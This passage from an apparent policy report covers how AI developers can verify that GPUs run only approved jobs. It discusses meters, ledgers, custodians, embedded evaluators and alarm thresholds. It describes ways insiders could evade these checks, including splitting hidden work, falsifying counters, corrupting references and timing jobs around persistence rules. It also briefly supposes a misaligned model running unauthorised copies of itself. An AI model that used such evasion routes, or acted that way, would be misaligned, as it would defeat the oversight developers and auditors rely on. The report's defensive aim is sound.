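Gargiulo and Kulp also note that an outside checker needs physical access to the machines and probably a continuous presence on site, and that the probe itself needs protection against tampering. The probe provides only one kind of reading, although much faster than the GPU's counters. At five servers to a rack, the imagined cluster would need only 250 rack meters, far fewer than the probes needed to cover every GPU, but the rack meters would be less precise. A meter also covers only the supply it is attached to, so Baker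 and colleagues suggest inspecting for unmetered cables and backup generators, and comparing the readings with the heat and cooling at the site.

The two approaches also depend on each other. Re-running declared work reduces what a power meter can miss only if the checker knows the GPU's clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues say the checker could learn it from a signed reading from the GPU, a site-wide policy that fixes the clock, or an outside sensor that picks up the chip's electromagnetic emissions, but that none of these can be deployed today. If the signed reading becomes available first, the best use of an outside meter will rely on a protected reading from inside the chip.

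Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer and compared the GPU's reported power with readings from an external smart plug that measured the whole machine. They recommend monitoring at several levels, so that someone would have to evade all of them at once.

For an organisation worried about its own staff, external meters seem the better place to start. A company's facilities team and system administrators are usually different people, so a meter controlled by the facilities team provides some independence immediately. Under a treaty, outsiders have to protect every instrument against everyone inside, because the operator controls the whole building. The company could still ask its chip suppliers for protected counters now, since they take a long time to develop.

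### An approved job used for something else

A researcher can misuse an approved job without access to any instrument. If a team approved to test one model fine-tunes another instead, every instrument reading is accurate and only the job's stated purpose is false.

A signature check or a re-run could expose the switch, but the researcher may also control some of the evidence used in those checks. If the researcher hands over the model and code after the job, a successful re-run proves only that those files work. Someone else therefore needs to record hashes of the model and code when the job starts.

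Thiergart and colleagues' draft proposes that machines in the most protected parts of a developer's network, which hold the model weights, run only code that has passed testing and been signed. This would prevent a single researcher from deciding alone which programs run there, but it would slow down teams that change their code every day. It also wouldn't control which data an approved program processes.

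An insider could also hide half the off-books work in an approved job and half on servers that should be idle, so that each part stays below the checker's threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold for each check. If the smallest misuse that mattered on the imagined cluster were 1,920 GPU-hours a day, the checker would investigate approved jobs or idle servers once either had 960 unexplained GPU-hours in a day.

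### Collusion

An organisation can measure its protection by counting how many people would have to cooperate to make every record match. In the example of the 16 servers under repair, the administrator could do it alone. If the facilities team controlled the rack-meter readings, hiding the work would take two people. If the job also spread across several servers, the switches would record its traffic, so the administrator would also need the network engineer's help.

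Each extra person might report the scheme. If every helper has a probability q of reporting it, the chance that it stays secret is:

Chance of secrecy = (1 − q)^(number of helpers)

If q is 10%, a scheme with two helpers stays secret 81% of the time, and one with 30 helpers stays secret only 4% of the time. Baker and colleagues rely on this effect for large projects. They count 287 credited contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. An off-books fine-tuning job might need only two or three people, so the chance of a leak is much smaller. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to reduce the number of people needed to develop models.

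An organisation can try to raise the chance that an insider reveals falsified records. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring employees to regularly visit an office secured by an outside checker, so that a visit doesn't single anyone out as a whistleblower. They also suggest anonymous reports and financial rewards, and note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers $600 million in 2023. Interviews might reveal inconsistent stories, but how well this works depends on how well people lie.

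Thiergart and colleagues' draft requires two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models, and two people to be present in the most protected areas. This gives little protection if both answer to a manager who is the wrongdoer. The organisation should probably choose pairs from different reporting lines and change the pairs from time to time.

Some helpers may be AI agents. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned or compromised models as a separate kind of insider threat, but their draft contains no measures specific to that threat. A developer that lets agents administer its cluster should give them their own row in the table. It should also treat copies of one model as one controller, because a secret loyalty in the model would affect every copy. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations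 and to report them. People could remove that training, but anyone who did would become another potential witness.

### A corrupted reference recording

Accurate meter readings can mislead a checker who compares them with a bad reference. Suppose the facilities team controls the rack meters, but a system administrator made the reference recordings of approved work. The administrator then controls one side of the comparison, so the meter readings are no longer independent evidence of what kind of work is running. In earlier tests, a short stretch of hidden training in the reference could make a check miss similar training later.

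The reference and the program that interprets the readings therefore need to be controlled by someone other than the people they might expose. Rahman and Tajdari describe a worst case in which someone infiltrates the regulator, replaces its classifier with a compromised version and compromises the monitored hardware. A company would face an equivalent risk if its system administrators could update the monitoring program without review.

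The machine that produced the reference could also be compromised. Baker and colleagues propose several checks for this:

- Convert the code to run on a different type of chip and see whether it gives roughly the same results.
- Calculate how the work should perform on the original chip and compare the measurements with the calculation.
- Emulate the chip in software. An expert they interviewed said this costs around 10,000 times as much computing, so it only suits very small samples.

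A company worried about an administrator rather than the chip's manufacturer could use an easier check, in which a second team records the same job on a server the administrator has never controlled.

### When the approver is the wrongdoer

Suppose a research director approves 128 GPUs for two weeks (43,008 GPU-hours) of "robustness experiments". The job actually trains a model to be secretly loyal to the director, but the ledger entry correctly lists the model, code and data it uses. The counters, meters and network records all match the entry. Attestation confirms that the approved software loaded, and a re-run reproduces the result. The director has hidden the job's purpose without anyone falsifying a measurement, so the matching records don't show whether the job should have run.

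Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. A checker first has to confirm that a declaration is accurate, then test whether the declared model, data and code are acceptable. They argue that a checking system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a rational violator will choose to exploit it. Adding more meters would not help against a director who has no need to evade them.

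The best protection is to prevent anyone who wants a job from approving it. The ledger should name the requester and the approver separately, and large or sensitive jobs should need a second approver who doesn't report to the first. A director could still persuade a subordinate to make the request, so the second approver has to understand the work well enough to question it.

Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially view some of their employer's declarations. If the director's entry says the safety team will use the results, members of that team could point out that they never asked for them. A checker can also ask whether the amount of computing makes sense for the stated purpose. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to have used $1 billion of computing for weather simulations.

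Someone also has to examine the training data and look inside the finished model, because black-box tests can miss a secret loyalty.

A chief executive is harder to control than a research director because every approver and reviewer may ultimately answer to the chief executive. A second approver is much less useful if the chief executive can dismiss them or order someone to rewrite the ledger afterwards, so the records need a custodian whom the chief executive can't command. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet their own staff well enough for the highest level of security, or whether governments would have to be involved.

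## Who should hold the records

The meter readings need the same protection from a chief executive's orders as the ledger. A custodian is a person or body that holds the records, can't alter them without being noticed and doesn't take orders to alter them.

### Five tests for a custodian

A good custodian would meet five conditions:

1. It has no power to run or approve jobs, so it never checks its own work.
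2. It doesn't report to anyone who runs or approves them.
3. It has the skill to read the data and can tell a broken sensor from a hidden job.
4. It has the right to investigate, which means seeing raw readings, entering the data centre and interviewing staff without asking permission each time.
5. It can report to someone outside management, such as a board committee, a regulator or the public.

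Accountants have long practised separation of duties, under which the person who approves a payment shouldn't also make it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes the rule in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must follow and many companies adopt by choice. NIST tells organisations to write down which duties need different people and to set access rights to match. It gives the example that staff who administer access rights shouldn't also administer the audit logs, which closely fits the case of compute records.

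Separation of duties, like the two-person rule for sensitive models, is weak if both people answer to the same executive. The custodian of the records therefore also needs its own reporting line and a way to report findings outside management.

### How the candidates compare

The entries below are judgements about what each candidate is usually like, and particular companies will differ.

| Candidate | No power over jobs | Separate reporting line | Skill | Right to investigate | Reports outside management |
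| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure team | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Security team | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Internal audit | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Yes, to the board |
| Cloud provider | No: has host access | Partly: often a business partner | Yes | Only by contract | Only if a law requires it |
| Colocation provider | Yes | Yes, but the developer pays it | For power only | No | No |
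| Chip vendor | Yes, but signs the firmware | Yes, but sells to the developer | For counters | No | No |
| Embedded evaluator | Yes | Partly: the developer chooses it | For models more than meters | Within an agreed scope | Yes, by publishing |
| Government inspector | Yes | Yes | Varies | If a law grants it | Yes |

The infrastructure team already collects the readings and can usually tell quickly when a sensor has failed. But its administrators are also best placed to run a hidden job, and they can falsify most of the evidence that comes from the servers. The team should keep a working copy of the records, and someone outside the team should hold the authoritative copy.

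A security team knows how to investigate colleagues, and it can match a gap in the readings to a login that happened at the same time. But its engineers often have administrative access to the same servers, and its head normally reports to an executive.

Internal audit, the department that checks whether a company follows its own rules, is probably the best candidate within a developer to hold the records. Under the profession's standards, its head answers to the board, even if the chief executive handles administrative matters such as expenses. Few auditors could interpret a power trace, so the department would have to hire some engineers. It is also only as independent as the board, which is a problem where a founder controls the board. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit department, but a private company may not have one.

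Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers should hold the records. Governments already require banks and airlines to keep records and verify identities, and a cloud provider holds billing and basic technical data for its own business reasons. A developer's chief executive can't order the provider's staff to delete those records. However, many leading AI companies either run their own data centres or have close partnerships with a provider, as OpenAI has with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. Heim and colleagues want the rules to apply even when the provider is part of the AI company, so that nobody can escape them by calling the use internal, but that wouldn't make the provider independent.

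A colocation provider rents out space, power and cooling for machines that its customer owns. It often meters the electricity because it charges for it, which makes it a very good holder of power data. It is a poor holder of other records because it usually has no login to the servers, doesn't know which jobs the customer approved, and has no right to ask.

Chip vendors understand the counters better than anyone. In December 2025, Nvidia announced a monitoring service that collects data on GPU utilisation, power use, configuration and errors across a customer's whole fleet. An administrator could not alter or delete a copy of the readings held on the vendor's systems. But the customer chooses whether to install the service, and the program that sends the readings runs on the customer's servers, where anyone with host access could tamper with it.

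### Outside evaluators and the terms of their access

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the best case for this arrangement. Tests of a finished model shortly before release miss risks that arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally. Some risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. Checking compute records against approved jobs helps answer a similar question, whether any jobs ran off the books.

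But the developer chooses its evaluators and sets their terms. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR said OpenAI's review hadn't changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

Terms have since improved at Anthropic. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest of three tiers of access and needs approval to publish.

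Financial ties are another weakness. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

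A custodian also has to be able to talk to staff, because often only one engineer can explain a mismatch in the records. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors from Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved in advance. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

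Staff may be nervous about talking anyway. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

The workload is also a problem. METR has six people at Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, a security consultant doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer, since large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The signature check described earlier might raise about 1,700 false alarms a day on the imagined cluster's idle GPUs. Each of the six evaluators would have to check more than 280 a day, so someone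 else would need to do the first sorting.

### Government inspectors and China's meters

A law can give an inspector powers that no contract with a developer is likely to include, such as entering a site without notice or imposing a fine. The inspector also doesn't depend on the developer's fees.

*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from a company that is developing its own unit for measuring compute, describes how China already checks operators' computing capacity. Operators report their capacity every quarter, including capacity they are still building or planning. Random field inspections cover at least a tenth of machine rooms, and provincial communications authorities inspect electricity and traffic meters.

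The system measures how much computing a region has, not how it was used. Operators convert all their chips to one figure, the theoretical peak speed with 32-bit numbers. If the imagined cluster's GPUs were H100s, it would report about 0.67 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, whether they ran approved jobs, hidden jobs or nothing. Li and colleagues also note that quarterly reports are far too coarse for tracking individual jobs. An inspector could use an electricity meter to expose an operator who claims 10,000 GPUs and has 1,000, but a week of secret fine-tuning on ten servers wouldn't affect the report.

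So the Chinese system is a precedent for the inspector's legal right to see the meters, but much less of a precedent for how to use the readings. To find off-books jobs, an inspectorate would need readings every few seconds, a copy of the job ledger and staff who could interpret both.

A more serious objection to a government custodian is that Forethought's report on coups lists heads of state and military officials among the likely culprits, and a government with detailed records of every developer's computing would know what each one could do. Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could centralise information and power, expose secrets and hinder innovation. They suggest limits such as restricting it to large-scale computing, thoroughly vetting the sensors and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The first limit would also exclude the small jobs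 that matter most for secret loyalties, so the government seems better suited to inspecting as a backstop than to keeping the records day to day.

### Holding the ledger and the meter data separately

No candidate passes every test, but the ledger and the meter data can have different custodians. The ledger's custodian has to understand approvals and be willing to question a manager, while the meter data's custodian mainly has to control the instruments physically and must have no access to the servers. Several candidates are well suited to one of these roles, though they would be poor custodians of all the records.

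| Ledger | Meter data | Fewest people who could make false records match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure team | Infrastructure team | One administrator |
| Infrastructure team | Facilities team | Two people, who may answer to the same executive |
| Internal audit | Facilities team, with a signed copy to an outside evaluator | Two people, and the copy has to be false from the start |
| Internal audit | Colocation provider | Two people at different companies |

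Requesters and approvers would still write the ledger entries, and internal audit would receive a copy of each one at the moment of approval. If an administrator later changed 16 servers from "idle" to "under repair", the working ledger would no longer match the copy, and that mismatch alone would be reason to ask about the change.

The arrangement moves some of the weakness to whoever compares the two sets of records. An analyst who does this alone can ignore a mismatch without anyone's help. Internal audit and an outside evaluator could each run the comparison on the same data, and any disagreement between them would show that one had made a mistake or was hiding something.

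Separate custody doesn't help against a director who approves a job for a private purpose. It also fails if the same administrator manages the computers where both custodians keep their data.

### Making changes visible

Part of the definition of a custodian is that it can't alter the records unnoticed, and this depends more on how it stores them than on who it is. NIST's catalogue tells organisations to protect audit records from unauthorised access, change and deletion. It then offers stronger versions of the control:

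- Keep the records on a physically separate system.
- Use cryptography to protect them against changes.
- Let only a few of the people with administrative access manage the logs.
- Write the records to media that nobody can overwrite.
- Require two people to approve moving or deleting them.

NIST includes the first three in its baseline for systems where a failure would do severe harm, and leaves the last two optional. The optional ones are among the most useful for compute records, because the person to guard against may be an administrator.

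An append-only log adds protection that doesn't depend on special hardware. It links its entries in a chain, as Liu and Sharma's training record does:

New hash = hash of (previous hash + new entry)

An administrator who controls the whole log could change an entry from Tuesday and recompute every later hash, so the custodian has to send the latest hash to other people at regular intervals. Anyone who kept Wednesday's hash could then prove that the log no longer matches it. On the imagined cluster, internal audit, the facilities team and the evaluator might each receive the latest hash every hour.

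A Merkle tree lets a checker confirm one entry without reading the whole log. It hashes the entries' hashes together in pairs, then does the same with the results, until a single hash covers the entire log. One reading a second from each of the 1,250 servers makes 108 million readings a day. To show that one reading belongs to that day's log, the custodian has to supply only 27 hashes, less than a kilobyte. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to catch fraudulent website certificates.

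None of this makes a false reading true. If someone has altered the meter, the log will preserve the wrong numbers perfectly.

Nuclear inspectors sometimes share an instrument with a plant's operator because a second one would cost too much or get in the way. The IAEA uses "authentication" to mean measures that assure inspectors that data came from a known sensor and that nobody altered, removed or substituted it. Inspectors put equipment in enclosures that show signs of tampering, attach seals, sign data close to the sensor and test instruments against standards they control.

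Rack meters raise the same problem, since the facilities team needs the readings for cooling and billing. Each meter could sign its readings and send copies to both the facilities team and the custodian. The custodian would seal the meter's case and sometimes clamp its own portable meter onto the same cable.

These spot checks don't have to cover every rack at once. Suppose the custodian tests 25 of the imagined cluster's 250 rack meters each month, chosen at random. Each rack holds five servers, so an insider hiding 16 busy servers would have to tamper with at least four meters. The custodian would have about a 35% chance of testing at least one of those four in any month, and about an 82% chance over four months. The custodian should choose the racks on the day of each test so that the insider can't learn them in advance.

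### What power data gives away

Developers have good reasons to keep this data private. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2022), Maia, Xiao and colleagues placed a three-dollar magnetic sensor near a GPU's power cable while the GPU answered a single query, and could infer the type, size and order of the network's layers from the signal. The networks they tested were far smaller than a frontier model, and a large cluster would be harder to read. But a current probe like the one Gargiulo and Kulp used is a much better instrument, and it sits in roughly the same place.

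Slower meters, which take readings once or twice a second, can still show how long each training step takes, when a run crashed and how often the team saves the model. The imagined training job on 1,024 GPUs would use about 243,000 kWh in ten days if its servers drew 7.92 kW each, and a competitor who knew only that total could estimate the amount of computing to within a small multiple.

Anthropic names compute and training information as examples of what it can't publish because it is commercially sensitive. This makes some sharing possible and some very unlikely. The custodian can pass on less detail at each step away from the machines:

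| Who receives it | What they receive | What they could infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sealed server on site | Every reading from every server, about 108 million a day | Step times, crashes and possibly parts of the design |
| The custodian's staff | Hourly energy for each server (30,000 figures a day) and any alarms | The size and length of each job |
| An outside evaluator | The cluster's daily GPU-hour balance, the number of alarms and how each one ended | Roughly how much computing the company has and how busy it is |
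| The public | Whether unexplained compute exceeded a stated limit, and what the evaluator couldn't check | Very little |

Hourly figures average out the repeating pattern that training produces, so any program that looks for that pattern has to run on the sealed server and send out only alarms. The people who receive the alarms then have to trust that program.

Random checks can supply some of that trust. The sealed server publishes a hash of the day's readings before anyone knows which ones the evaluator will request. The evaluator then picks 200 of the 30,000 server-hours, receives only the raw readings for those hours, less than 1% of the total, and recalculates the totals from them. If someone had falsified the totals for 16 servers all day, the sample would have about a 92% chance of including at least one false total.

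The custodian can also limit what its own staff learn. In a post on confidential information, METR (2026) describes giving each unreleased model an animal codename and letting only the researchers on an evaluation see the model's output. A ledger holder could likewise replace project names with codes before anyone compares the ledger with the meters. Separate custody also helps, because the colocation provider would see power data without job names and internal audit would see job names without power traces.

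### What the 2026 commitments cover

An outside organisation has already examined compute data at a frontier developer. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and the company shared data on training and compute and results from unreleased models, and let it interview staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR wanted to know why Anthropic's models were improving faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's conclusion that growth in training compute hadn't sped up enough to be the cause.

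That is a different question from whether the GPUs ran only approved jobs. Anthropic supplied the figures, and the published accounts don't suggest that METR compared them with meters. The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Anthropic co-founder defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also said the assessment was separate from the company's pledge to embed evaluators.

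The embedded team at Anthropic may be able to go further. It has roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, and NDTV lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as exclusions, but not compute records. Because a detailed power trace can reveal architecture, though, Anthropic could reasonably refuse to share raw traces while still sharing GPU-hour balances.

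OpenAI's programme is narrower. The company signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the list of what assessors may see: model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and discussions with staff. The list doesn't name power readings or GPU usage records. "Monitoring systems" could be broad enough to include them, although in the assessments described so far it refers to systems that monitor model behaviour.

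The scope of METR's alignment assessment is a bigger limit than the list. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the terms of the assessment, which covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but a hidden job would be elsewhere on the cluster.

The commitment that most companies share is the White House accord of September 2026, whose signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord also covers internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Internal audit needs a body outside management, and a board committee could fill that role. But the accord is voluntary, and neither company's description of its pledge mentions compute records.

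Nvidia's monitoring service handles the most relevant data of these measures, but it is a commercial product for keeping machines working properly. Customers could show its readings to an auditor, but they have no duty to.

Evaluators could add compute records to their existing work fairly easily. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people who will spend four months at OpenAI, partly to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. Apollo warns elsewhere that a misaligned model might run copies of itself inside the company without permission. Those copies would need GPU-hours beyond those of the approved jobs, so a daily check of GPU use against approved jobs would give the team evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own logs.

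## Comparing the records and investigating a mismatch

When different custodians hold the ledger and the meter readings, someone has to compare the two often enough to catch a job while it is still running. An hourly comparison would be frequent enough for the imagined cluster, since the 29 GPU-hour fine-tuning job takes under four hours on one server. The amount of data shouldn't be an obstacle, since Shin and colleagues studied Summit's power records together with more than 840,000 jobs and 250,000 GPU failure logs.

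### The order of comparison

The comparison starts with checking that the clocks agree, because a server whose clock is ten minutes slow can make an approved job look as if it started before its approval. According to NIST's guidance for industrial systems, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-45*, investigators find the cause of an event more easily when logs from different systems line up. *Design of an energy aware petaflops class high performance cluster* (2023) lists synchronised timestamps, accurate sensors and frequent readings among the things that matter when matching power to workloads across several servers.

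A checker can test whether the records' clocks agree by running a ten-second burst of heavy work on each server and noting when the burst appears in each record. A few seconds of disagreement won't matter in an hourly comparison, but a large deliberate shift would, because an administrator who runs the time server could make hidden work appear to fall within the hours of an approved job. The rack meters should therefore take their time from a source that the administrator doesn't control.

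The checker then compares each GPU's state in the ledger with its counters:

| State in the ledger | Counters show work | Counters show no work | No readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved job | Compare the kind of work with the entry | Look for a crashed job | Count the hours as unexplained and check the rack meter |
| Idle or under repair | Flag | Check the rack meter before accepting it | Count the hours as unexplained and check the rack meter |

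This step needs a definition of idle. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) uses GPU utilisation below 5% for 30 minutes, which works for finding wasted machines but is too loose for finding hidden work. If a checker on the imagined cluster applied that limit to average utilisation, an insider could use almost 5% of the 14,000 idle GPU-hours each day without being flagged. That is about 700 GPU-hours, or 24 times what the small fine-tuning job needs.

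Next, the checker compares the servers' power readings with those from the rack meters, after subtracting the usual gap between them. Meta's engineers report in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* that readings from their racks' power supplies were consistently higher than those from more accurate instruments. The 70th percentile of each minute's readings was close to what the meters on the panels feeding the racks recorded. A checker who used each minute's highest reading instead would mistake measurement error for unexplained power use.

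Energy totals for each job are a poor substitute for these readings because a hidden job has no entry, and so no total. Sierra's management software, for example, stored one energy figure per job, according to *Understanding Power and Energy Utilization in Large Scale Production Physics Simulation Codes*.

The checker then adds up the racks' power readings and compares the total with the building meter. One unlisted rack of five training servers would add only about 0.4% to the building's load, so this step is useful mainly for finding large groups of machines that no rack meter covers.

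The checker next turns to network and attestation records, which are easier to use with a list of suspicious servers. For each server on the list, the checker can look up which machines it exchanged data with, whether it sent anything out of the building, and whether it restarted without a ledger entry. Steady traffic between two servers that share no approved job is a reason to treat them as one case.

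Finally, the checker ranks what remains. Sixteen servers flagged all day produce 3,072 flagged GPU-hours, but they are only one case to investigate. In a study of GPU faults, Bidollahkhani and colleagues set an alert budget under which only the top 1% of scores raised an alert. With that budget, one method produced 17 separate stretches of alerts and another produced 10, so the number of alerts is a poor guide to the workload. On the imagined cluster, a 1% budget would flag 2,400 GPU-hours a day. It seems better to base the length of the list on staff time. If two analysts can each close ten cases a day, the daily list should have about 20 cases.

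A mismatch's size and duration should affect its ranking, but disagreement between independent records should count for more. After an honest mistake in the ledger, the GPU counters and the rack meter still agree. If the meter shows work and the counters don't, someone may have falsified the counters. The checker should also pick a few low-ranked cases at random every day, so that an insider who knows the ranking can't rely on a low rank to avoid investigation.

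### How many false alarms to expect

The classifier built by Rahman and Tajdari mislabelled 3.06% of windows of other work as training. Suppose the checker on the imagined cluster combines each GPU's windows into one judgement an hour, and the error rate stays the same. If every GPU were doing permitted work other than training, the result would be:

240,000 GPU-hours × 0.0306 ≈ 7,300 false flags a day

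The hourly rate is an assumption, because the 3.06% comes from 30-second windows. Judging every window separately would produce about 880,000 flags a day. Fewer would need follow-up in practice, because many GPUs would be running approved training, where a training flag matches the ledger.

Kimpson's signature check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one GPU. At that rate, it would raise about 27,000 a day on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. With only one alarm to extrapolate from, and assuming false alarms arrive at random at a steady rate, the result is consistent with anything from about 700 to 150,000 a day, and even 700 would overwhelm a small team.

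The false flags are a bigger problem when the hidden job is small. If the classifier caught every hour of work on the 16 hidden servers, it would raise about 3,100 true flags alongside the 7,300 false ones, and an analyst picking flags at random would find the job quickly. The small fine-tuning job would add only 29 true flags, or about one in every 250 flags.

Requiring persistence, or agreement with a second record, reduces the load dramatically if the errors are independent. The last row assumes an invented error rate of 1% for the second record:

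| Rule | Calculation | False flags a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One flagged hour | 240,000 × 0.0306 | 7,300 |
| Two flagged hours in a row | 240,000 × 0.0306² | 225 |
| Three flagged hours in a row | 240,000 × 0.0306³ | 7 |
| One flagged hour, and a second record that also disagrees with the ledger | 240,000 × 0.0306 × 0.01 | 73 |

The three-hour rule makes short jobs easier to hide. The small fine-tuning job could escape it by starting at ten past the hour, because the job would then fill only two whole clock hours. The rule also makes well-disguised jobs harder to catch. If the classifier has a 43% chance of detecting a disguised job in any hour, the chance of detecting it three hours in a row is only 8%, although a job that ran for days would give the classifier many chances.

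Real errors probably aren't independent, though. Suppose all the classifier's mistakes came from one approved evaluation that always looks like training and runs on 306 GPUs. The classifier would flag it every hour of the day, and a persistence rule would remove almost none of the 7,300 flags. Grouping the flags would work much better, because all of them trace back to one ledger entry.

Some evidence suggests that false alarms cluster. Kimpson's check flagged 0.1% of idle windows one day and 9% the next. It also flagged five of 850 windows of ordinary text generation, each of which was the first window of its run.

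Agreement between two records is also weaker evidence when one cause can affect both. If a routine hardware test triggered both the classifier and the rack-meter check in 0.5% of GPU-hours, it would produce 1,200 joint flags a day, about 16 times the 73 expected by chance.

Two readings may come from the same sensor. *Evaluating the Energy Measurements of the IBM POWER9 On-Chip Controller* (2023) compared a server's total power as reported by its management controller and by a controller on the processor. The two matched, but both figures could plausibly come from the same sensors, so the match didn't show that either was accurate. The close match between readings from the rack's power outlets and the server's power supplies is better evidence, because they measure different points on the power path. Readings that share an administrator pose a similar problem. *Design of an energy aware petaflops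 class high performance cluster* describes a system that takes up to 8,000 accurately timed power readings a second, but all of them pass through the management controller.

The checker can also accumulate evidence over a whole day. Kimpson and colleagues designed their building-meter test to raise a false alarm on about 0.1% of days. They didn't study individual servers, but if a similar test worked on them, the imagined cluster's 1,250 servers would raise one or two false alarms a day. The 0.1% rate assumes that honest windows are independent, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that a real site's false alarms could be correlated, for example because of a background load that lasts for weeks.

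Rahman and Tajdari's classifier estimates the probability that each window is training, so a checker can set different thresholds for different servers without retraining the classifier. The threshold can be lower on servers that should be idle than on a busy inference service.

### Innocent explanations

Most flags will probably have a dull cause. Each common cause leaves traces that an analyst can check:

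| Explanation | What the records look like | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health test | Short bursts of work at fixed times | Compare the length and the program's hash with the approved test |
| Burn-in of new or repaired hardware | Hours or days near full power | Find the delivery or repair record for that serial number, and who requested the test |
| Failed job | GPUs idle under an approved job, or busy after its recorded end | Trace the remaining process to the job that started it |
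| Dummy work that smooths power swings | High, steady power | Look for the setting in the job's entry, then switch it off briefly and watch the meter |
| Wrong ledger entry | One server busy without a job, and another idle with one | Look for the opposite error elsewhere and for a record of the move |
| Missing telemetry | No readings for some GPUs | Compare the rack meter and look for a driver error |

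Health tests should be short. In the half-hourly checks at the Göttingen centre, the GPUs ran only a small test program. An hour of heavy work doesn't fit that description, even if the ticket is labelled as a health test.

Failed jobs are likely to be a common cause of mismatches. According to *GPUAlert* (2026), roughly two in five jobs on a production-scale GPU cluster fail before they complete, and a crashed job can go unreported for hours. On the imagined cluster, a crashed job that held 64 GPUs for four hours would leave 256 GPU-hours approved but idle. That isn't off-books use, although an insider could run unapproved work during those hours.

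Dummy work is more confusing, because it looks like real computing. *EasyRider* describes a program that gradually raises the GPUs' power before the first training step. When one GPU saves a copy of the model and its power falls, the others do extra matrix multiplications to keep the total steady. Meta's version takes up no GPU memory, and engineers turn it on with a single setting. If Meta's program kept running after a job ended, the GPU would draw a lot of power with almost nothing in memory, whereas a hidden model has to take up memory. But the memory reading comes from the GPU's own counters, so the analyst shouldn't rely on it if an administrator is a suspect.

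Some servers fail repeatedly. One in Göttingen lost contact with GPUs three times in ten months, and another did so twice in about a month. Bidollahkhani and colleagues treat repeated failures as a reason to quarantine or replace a server. Security is another reason, because an insider could pick a machine whose missing records nobody questions any more.

A checker could save time by keeping a list of harmless patterns. Kimpson and colleagues suggest this for power cycles, following gravitational-wave researchers, who discard signals that match known interference from their instruments. On an A100, for example, the card's own power controller produced a cycle that repeated 0.31–0.45 times a second whenever the load varied. They also point out that an operator who knows the list can adjust a training run to match something on it. Every row in the table has the same weakness, so the checker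 should record how many GPU-hours each explanation accounts for each week and investigate any total that starts growing.

### Following the 16 servers

In this imagined case, a system administrator trains one model on 16 servers that the ledger lists as idle. The administrator has falsified the GPU counters to show no work, but the facilities team controls the rack meters.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
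| Monday 22:00 | The training job starts |
| Monday 23:00 | Three racks read 39.6 kW instead of 9.3 kW, and a fourth reads 39.6 kW instead of 33.5 kW |
| Tuesday 01:00 | The mismatch has lasted three hours, so the 16 servers become one case at the top of the list |
| Tuesday 01:30 | The analyst finds no health test, burn-in request, repair ticket or record of a moved job |
| Tuesday 02:00 | The custodians save the evidence, and the analyst informs internal audit |
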